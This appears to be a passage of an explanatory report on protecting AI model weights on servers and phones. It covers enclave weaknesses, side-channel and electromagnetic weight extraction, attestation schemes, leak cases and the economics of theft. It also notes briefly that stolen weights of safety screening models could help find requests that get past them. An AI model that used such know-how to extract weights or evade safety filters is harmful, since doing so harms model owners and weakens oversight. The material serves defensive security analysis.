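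Intel revised its memory paper in April 2026 but promised no stronger protection than before. Some of its processors can store a short check value with each block of memory, which helps detect altered data. The check can't detect an attacker who only observes memory, and Intel still offers no protection against replay in this mode. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing chips. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

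If a chip maker does fix the problem in new processors, a model's owner can refuse to release the key to older ones, as it can to those running unpatched firmware. It would lose customers who had recently bought servers, and it would still be relying on the new chips to resist attacks that nobody has tried on them yet.

Several groups have proposed ways to prove who controls a machine. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A verifier then checks both the ordinary attestation and the organisation's certificate. This added about five milliseconds on Intel servers. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own chips. Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular machine is at a particular provider.

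These schemes would make one kind of theft harder. Without them, a thief could buy a spare Intel server, extract its signing key at home and use it to forge evidence. If the model's owner accepts only listed processors, a key from the spare server is useless, and the thief has to attack one of the listed machines.

Schemes that certify who controls a server don't help much when the customer is the suspected thief. If the customer is a bank, its certificate would correctly show that the bank controls the server, which the model's owner already knew. Sakurai's design does not cover attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. The schemes suit a cloud company or a guarded site. On a customer's premises, the owner would still need something that stops the customer from reaching the memory, such as a tamper-responding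 enclosure.

### Models split around an enclave

Designs that split or disguise a model to suit a phone's small enclave can fail without a physical attack on the enclave, because the phone's owner can see everything that passes between the enclave and the rest of the phone.

Many of the designs hide data by adding random numbers (noise) and removing their effect later. Generating noise takes time, so some systems prepare it in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies weaknesses in language-model systems that do this.

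The general danger is reuse. Suppose the enclave wants to hide the numbers 7 and 11, and adds the same secret number, 50, to both. The device's owner sees 57 and 61. He doesn't know either original number, but he knows that they differ by 4:

(11 + 50) − (7 + 50) = 4

With enough such differences, the attacker may be able to work out much of what the noise was supposed to hide. Using fresh noise for every request prevents this. *Amulet* uses fresh random matrices each time, but a developer who wanted a faster chatbot would have a strong reason to reuse them.

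A model that stays entirely inside an enclave can still leak. Neural networks apply an activation function to each number between layers, and many implementations access different parts of memory depending on the number's value. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that an attacker can use these access patterns to recover hidden parameters from a model in an enclave. Earlier methods of copying simple models through their answers needed about 100 requests per parameter, and the paper reports an attack that needs fewer. The attack runs in software on the device and needs no extra equipment. Developers could prevent it by writing activation functions that access memory the same way for every value.

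*Amulet* also depends on its enclave to protect secrets. The Intel laptop its designers used would have had the older type, whose changing ciphertext resisted attacks like TEE.fail. Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued those enclaves, partly because they were slow. A company using *Amulet* on new machines would need a different enclave, and *Amulet*'s security would depend on how well that enclave encrypts its memory.

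### Signals from edge chips

An enclave also doesn't stop a chip from giving off electromagnetic signals while it computes. The attack on NVIDIA's Jetson boards used such signals to recover part of a network from an ordinary GPU. Horvath and colleagues needed about five minutes for each 8-bit weight once they had lined up their measurements. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would take

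1,000,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 9,500 years

An attacker could split the analysis among many computers, but even with a thousand of them and no loss of efficiency, it would take nine and a half years. The later layers would probably take longer.

But a thief may not need every weight. *Kraken* (2026), which extends electromagnetic attacks to language models, notes that many companies fine-tune a public model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small set of weights. Anyone can download the rest. If a company's version had four million private weights, recovering them would take 38 years on one computer by the same calculation, or about two weeks on a thousand. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes an open model for its own use could therefore be easier to steal from than the maker of a large proprietary model, though its weights may also be worth less to anyone else.

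Researchers disagree about how much these methods will achieve. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by measuring a chip's power use is harder than people think. A cipher's key is perhaps 16 bytes long, and an attacker can check it by decrypting something. A model has millions or billions of weights, and small errors in each may add up. But a copied model can tolerate some errors, as the cold-boot attack on the Neural Compute Stick's host showed, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless.

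### Phone enclaves and packaged memory

There is much less public evidence about physical attacks on phone enclaves than on server enclaves. The best-known laboratory attack on an iPhone, Sergei Skorobogatov's work on the 5c, was on a model with no Secure Enclave. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits a permanent flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. It requires a cable connection and gives control of the main processor as the phone starts, but it does not by itself open the Secure Enclave, which has its own processor and boot ROM.

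Apple says the enclave in newer iPhones checks whether someone has physically altered its memory or put back old data. Intel says its server enclaves don't protect against either in their standard mode. Apple can add these checks partly because its enclave needs little memory. They help protect a model's key, but they don't cover the much larger memory that holds an app's decrypted model.

Some projects use a personal computer's enclave in the same limited way. Darkbloom, described in the forum post, runs AI models on volunteers' Macs. The Mac's Secure Enclave protects the keys, but only the operating system keeps the Mac's owner from getting at the model and its data. The post compares this to trusting that nobody can break into a well-secured program from the computer it runs on.

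Keeping secrets inside the chip avoids sending them over the memory connection, and Tesla's newer Autopilot computer does this with its decrypted weights. This is a sensible precaution, but on-chip memory has weaknesses too. In tests on three processors based on ARM designs, which nearly all phones use, researchers cut the main power and recovered data from on-chip memory with complete accuracy. They did not take a model, and the result doesn't show that a phone's enclave or Tesla's chip has the same flaw.

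Large models need more memory than fits on a processor, but designers can put the memory very close to it. Many phones have their memory stacked on top of the processor, and data-centre GPUs have theirs inside the same package. TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM all used a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. A phone or a GPU has no memory slot, so an attacker would have to reach much smaller connections, probably by taking the package apart, and could easily destroy the hardware.

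This gives some protection to weights in a GPU's memory, and it may be why the researchers attacked NVIDIA's attestation through the main processor. But a thief who forges an attestation can trick the owner into sending the model's key to a different machine, without touching the GPU's memory. Server makers also have good reasons to keep some memory removable. AMD's planned Verano processor for AI servers will use replaceable memory modules, because otherwise one memory fault could mean scrapping a whole board.

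Attackers got inside the packages of both the C-Chip and the Xbox 360's drive chip, so difficult access does not guarantee security. Memory packaged with a modern processor is much harder to reach than either chip, but nobody has published what an attack on it would cost or how often it would succeed.

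## How weights differ from console code

Firmware and weights are stored in the same kinds of chips, but thieves want them for different purposes. Some differences suggest that weights are harder to protect than console code, and others that they need less protection.

### One break or thousands

Console piracy makes money only if someone can repeat an attack cheaply on many machines, which is why the Xbox One's designers aimed to make each modified console cost its owner more than ten games. Take a modchip seller, with invented figures. He spends $200,000 on research and has 10,000 customers who will each pay $100. Parts and labour cost him $40 per console. The business pays if

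customers × (price − cost per console) > research

10,000 × ($100 − $40) = $600,000 > $200,000

If the manufacturer's next design raises the seller's cost to $110 per console, the seller loses $10 on every sale. This stops the piracy even though the manufacturer didn't prevent the first break.

Someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is worth $5 million to him and the attack costs the same as before. The theft pays if

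value of the model > research + cost of one extraction

$5,000,000 > $200,000 + $40

The increase from $40 to $110 ruined the modchip seller, but it would make no difference to someone stealing model weights. Even an extraction cost of $1 million would leave the thief with a large gain. The model's owner has to raise the total cost above $5 million on every machine that holds a copy, because the thief will choose the least protected one.

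Giving each device its own key helps a console maker much more than it helps a model's owner. Separate keys raise the cost per console in the first inequality, because the pirate has to attack each console. But the decrypted weights are the same on every phone, so they remain a shared secret, like the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys.

Apple puts identical copies of many of its smaller models on different products. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software and from two devices. The models do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. All 22 models in one of Apple's file formats were identical on the iPad and the iPhone. Of the 100 model bundles for Apple TV, 51 matched copies from other Apple devices byte for byte. A thief could therefore take many of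 these models from whichever product was easiest to extract files from.

He often would not have to break any encryption either. Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137 items, many of which came from system software that Apple distributes publicly. The true number may be somewhat lower, because their test counted some files on weak evidence. The models are small and Apple may see little reason to hide them, so the result may not apply to its language models.

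The best-known leaks of language models did not involve breaking into a device. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and they spread too widely for Meta to recall them. In January 2024 a language model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had watermarked that copy, but people still downloaded and ran it.

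Mistral's case is close to that of a company that puts its model on customers' servers. The customer as a whole need not be dishonest, since one employee is enough. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, made a similar calculation about a laboratory's own staff in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose that 50 people can read the weights and that each is 98% certain not to leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody does is

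0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 36%

The same arithmetic applies to 50 customers.

An attacker needs only one break, which supports the case for keeping valuable weights at guarded sites. But supporters of enclaves can also cite the two leaks, because the recipients had weights they could copy like any other file. If the recipients had been given only encrypted weights that ran inside an enclave, they would have had to attack the software or hardware to leak a usable copy.

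### Size

The storage a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For a model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each,

20,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10,000,000,000 bytes, or 10 GB

That is about 150,000 times the size of a 64-kilobyte boot ROM.

Real phone models can be smaller still. Apple's largest on-device model, which Simon (2026) measured on a Mac in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, stores its 20 billion parameters in a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per parameter. *Millie 2* (2026) describes running a much larger model, with 177 billion parameters, on phones at an average of 2.54 or 1.66 bits per weight. By the same formula, the two versions take up about 56 GB and 37 GB, which would fit on many current phones.

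Size makes theft over a network slower and easier to notice. An intruder who sends only 100 kilobytes a second to avoid attention could copy the boot ROM in less than a second, but would need about 28 hours to copy the 10 GB model. A frontier model of one terabyte would take nearly four months, during which the owner might notice the traffic or cut the connection. This is why RAND suggested limiting how much data can leave a guarded site.

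Someone holding the device doesn't have to send the data over a network. At one gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for a modern phone's storage, reading 10 GB takes ten seconds. Ordinary internet connections can also carry files of this size. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026), Apple automatically downloads a multi-gigabyte model to a Mac after the owner installs macOS 27.

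Comparing the size of model weights with that of a boot ROM exaggerates how much weights differ from console code. Modern console games take up tens of gigabytes, and pirates still share them online. A thief who has copied an encrypted model needs only a small key to decrypt it, as with encrypted firmware.

A model's size is an obstacle to methods that recover weights one at a time, such as the electromagnetic attack on NVIDIA's Jetson boards. It also affects what an attacker can find in memory. Apple stores its 20-billion-parameter model in flash, and the device loads only some of the weights for each request. Simon found that two seconds after a long request, the model and its safety models together took up about 2.1 GB of memory. A copy of the memory made then would have lacked much of the model. Apple chose this design to save memory, so any gain in secrecy is probably accidental.

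On phones, though, a model's size also makes it harder to protect. A boot ROM and its keys fit inside a protected chip, but a multi-gigabyte model is too big for most phone enclaves. Overall, size helps the owner of a guarded data centre far more than the owner of a model on someone else's device.

### Errors

A processor follows a program exactly, so one wrong bit can turn an instruction into a different one and crash the machine. Some wrong bits are harmless because they fall in unused space or in a picture, but a person copying firmware can't count on that, so the arcade volunteers had to check their transcriptions carefully.

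A model's output depends on huge numbers of weights together, so small errors in many of them may change it very little, as the cold-boot attack on the Neural Compute Stick's host showed. Companies rely on the same tolerance when they compress models. Apple (2025) trained its earlier 3-billion-parameter phone model to work with 2-bit weights. Quartz reports that the start-up PrismML cut a 27.8-billion-parameter model from about 54 GB to as little as 3.9 GB. According to the company, the compressed versions lost a few percentage points of accuracy, and factual knowledge declined before reasoning and coding did. People still wanted the leaked Mistral model even though it was also a compressed copy.

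But compression is weak evidence about stolen copies. The developer chooses which details to lose and can train the model to cope, whereas errors from a physical attack may fall anywhere. It also matters what the wrong bit encodes. In *Millie 2*, each compressed weight is a small code multiplied by a scale that a whole group of weights shares:

weight = scale × code

Suppose the scale is 0.02 and the possible codes are −1, 0 and 1. An error in one code changes one weight by at most 0.04. If an error changes the scale to 2, every non-zero weight in the group becomes 100 times too large.

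Changing a few bytes can greatly alter a small model's output. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in an Apple model that predicts whom the user will contact or interact with. This reversed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They chose the change deliberately, so random errors would usually do less damage, but the result shows that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good copy.

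A model can still work when some of its weights are copied with errors. This gives some support to the view that attackers who physically hold a device will defeat its protections, mainly for attacks that read weights imperfectly from memory or from a chip's signals.

### Shelf life

Console makers need their protection to last for years. Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in 2005 and its successor in 2013, so an attack in the third year still threatened five years of game sales. A language model loses its lead much sooner. One way to estimate how soon is to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

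On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a combined index of tests 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the best open and closed models on each day from January to late May 2026. It found that open models lagged by an average of four months, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model needed a higher score.

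Both estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and these comparisons leave them out.

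A thief who stole a leading public model would therefore gain a lead of perhaps three to ten months over someone who waited for a free equivalent. This supports the argument that hardware only needs to resist attack for a limited time. An enclave that protected a new model for one year would have provided most of the commercial benefit expected of it, whereas one year of protection would be disappointing for a console.

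But a company can release a new model for servers or phones that attackers have already been studying for three years. A model that soon loses its value may therefore rely on old hardware protections for as long as it is worth stealing.

How soon a model becomes outdated also matters less when the danger is misuse. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model could help someone do something terrible, a better model from its maker a few months later would not reassure him. A thief can also train away a model's safety restrictions and use it without the owner's monitoring.

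Open models complicate this argument, because a dangerous ability may become freely available anyway after a delay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it tested, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. By October, the gap was six to seven months on Epoch AI's own measure of hacking skills, according to its *Open-weight models*.

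AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Stealing a closed model would shorten or eliminate that time. The theft could do more harm if the model had an ability that no developer was willing to release openly, because no open release would eventually make the theft irrelevant.

### What phones held in 2026

In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple's AI features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models". In June, Apple introduced five models that it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two of them run on Apple's devices. The smaller has 3 billion parameters. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is the 20-billion-parameter model that Simon measured, and it uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

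The new features reached iPhones that September with iOS 27, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*. *Apple Intelligence Now Needs Up to 14GB of iPhone Storage* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the features need up to 14 GB of storage on the newest iPhones and 8 GB on older ones. Most iPhones can't run the larger model, which needs at least 12 GB of working memory, according to TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM*.

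Apple and Google have not explained exactly how the phone models derive from Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled all five from unspecified Gemini models. If so, someone who extracted the weights from an iPhone would have a much smaller model trained to imitate Gemini, not Gemini's own weights. The only trace of Google that Simon could measure from outside was the model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments it works with. That vocabulary matched the one used by Gemma 3, a model whose weights Google has already published.

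The phone model is also limited. Apple's guide for developers advises against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. Simon compared four models on the same Mac using 20 maths problems, and Apple's came last, behind three open models that anyone can download. A competitor might learn something from how Apple runs such a large model in so little memory, but it would have little reason to steal the weights for their general ability.

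Google's phone models offer even less to a thief who wants general ability. Google (2026) wrote in April that its phone model, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices. Chou and Chang (2026) explained in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would build on Gemma 4, an open model, and arrive on phones later that year. The two Gemma 4 models for phones are 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB, according to Android Authority. Anyone could already download them, so a thief who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would gain only the changes Google had made.

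Some AI models on phones are worth protecting for other reasons. Simon found two small safety models running alongside Apple's main model, apparently to screen requests. An attacker who had their weights could look for requests that get past them, as researchers did with Google's image filter.

Apple and Google thus seem to put their less valuable secrets on phones, whether or not theft was their reason. Apple runs its three most capable models on servers, including the strongest, which uses NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. A model on a phone that is only slightly better than a free one may need only ordinary protection, even if a determined owner could eventually extract it. That reasoning does not apply to Gemini on a customer's own server, because Google is selling a leading model to customers who find the free ones inadequate.

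### Hobbyists, firms and states

The people behind the documented console attacks were mostly hobbyists with little money, and hobbyists may care less about weights than about consoles. Open-weight models already give them something to run and modify, much as the Xbox One's developer mode did, so few will spend a year attacking a server for a model when they can download one that is three months behind.

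Firms have stronger reasons than hobbyists to steal model weights. The shared licences in the 2020 Android study suggest that some app developers were already using phone models without paying for them. A large company could pay for laboratory work that hobbyists could not afford, and saving hundreds of millions of dollars in training would justify the expense. However, the company would have to hide its copy from the model's owner, its own employees and the courts, which would limit how it could use the model.

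A state has less to fear from a lawsuit and can be very patient. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence. The attackers tampered with a software company's updates to install backdoors in the systems of 18,000 organisations. They chose more than 200 of these for further attack and went undetected for about 14 months. They worked over networks, without needing physical access to hardware, but the case shows how much effort a state will put into stealing information.

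States can also collect flaws that other people find. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report software vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. Console hackers usually publish the flaws they find eventually, and the manufacturer can then fix the next model. A state would keep a flaw in an enclave secret, so the owners of the models inside might trust that enclave for years.

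AI is making some of these skills less scarce. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. This doesn't help anyone open a chip, but most of the AI models that researchers have extracted from phones so far required only software skills, and consoles stayed secure as long as they did partly because skilled people were scarce.
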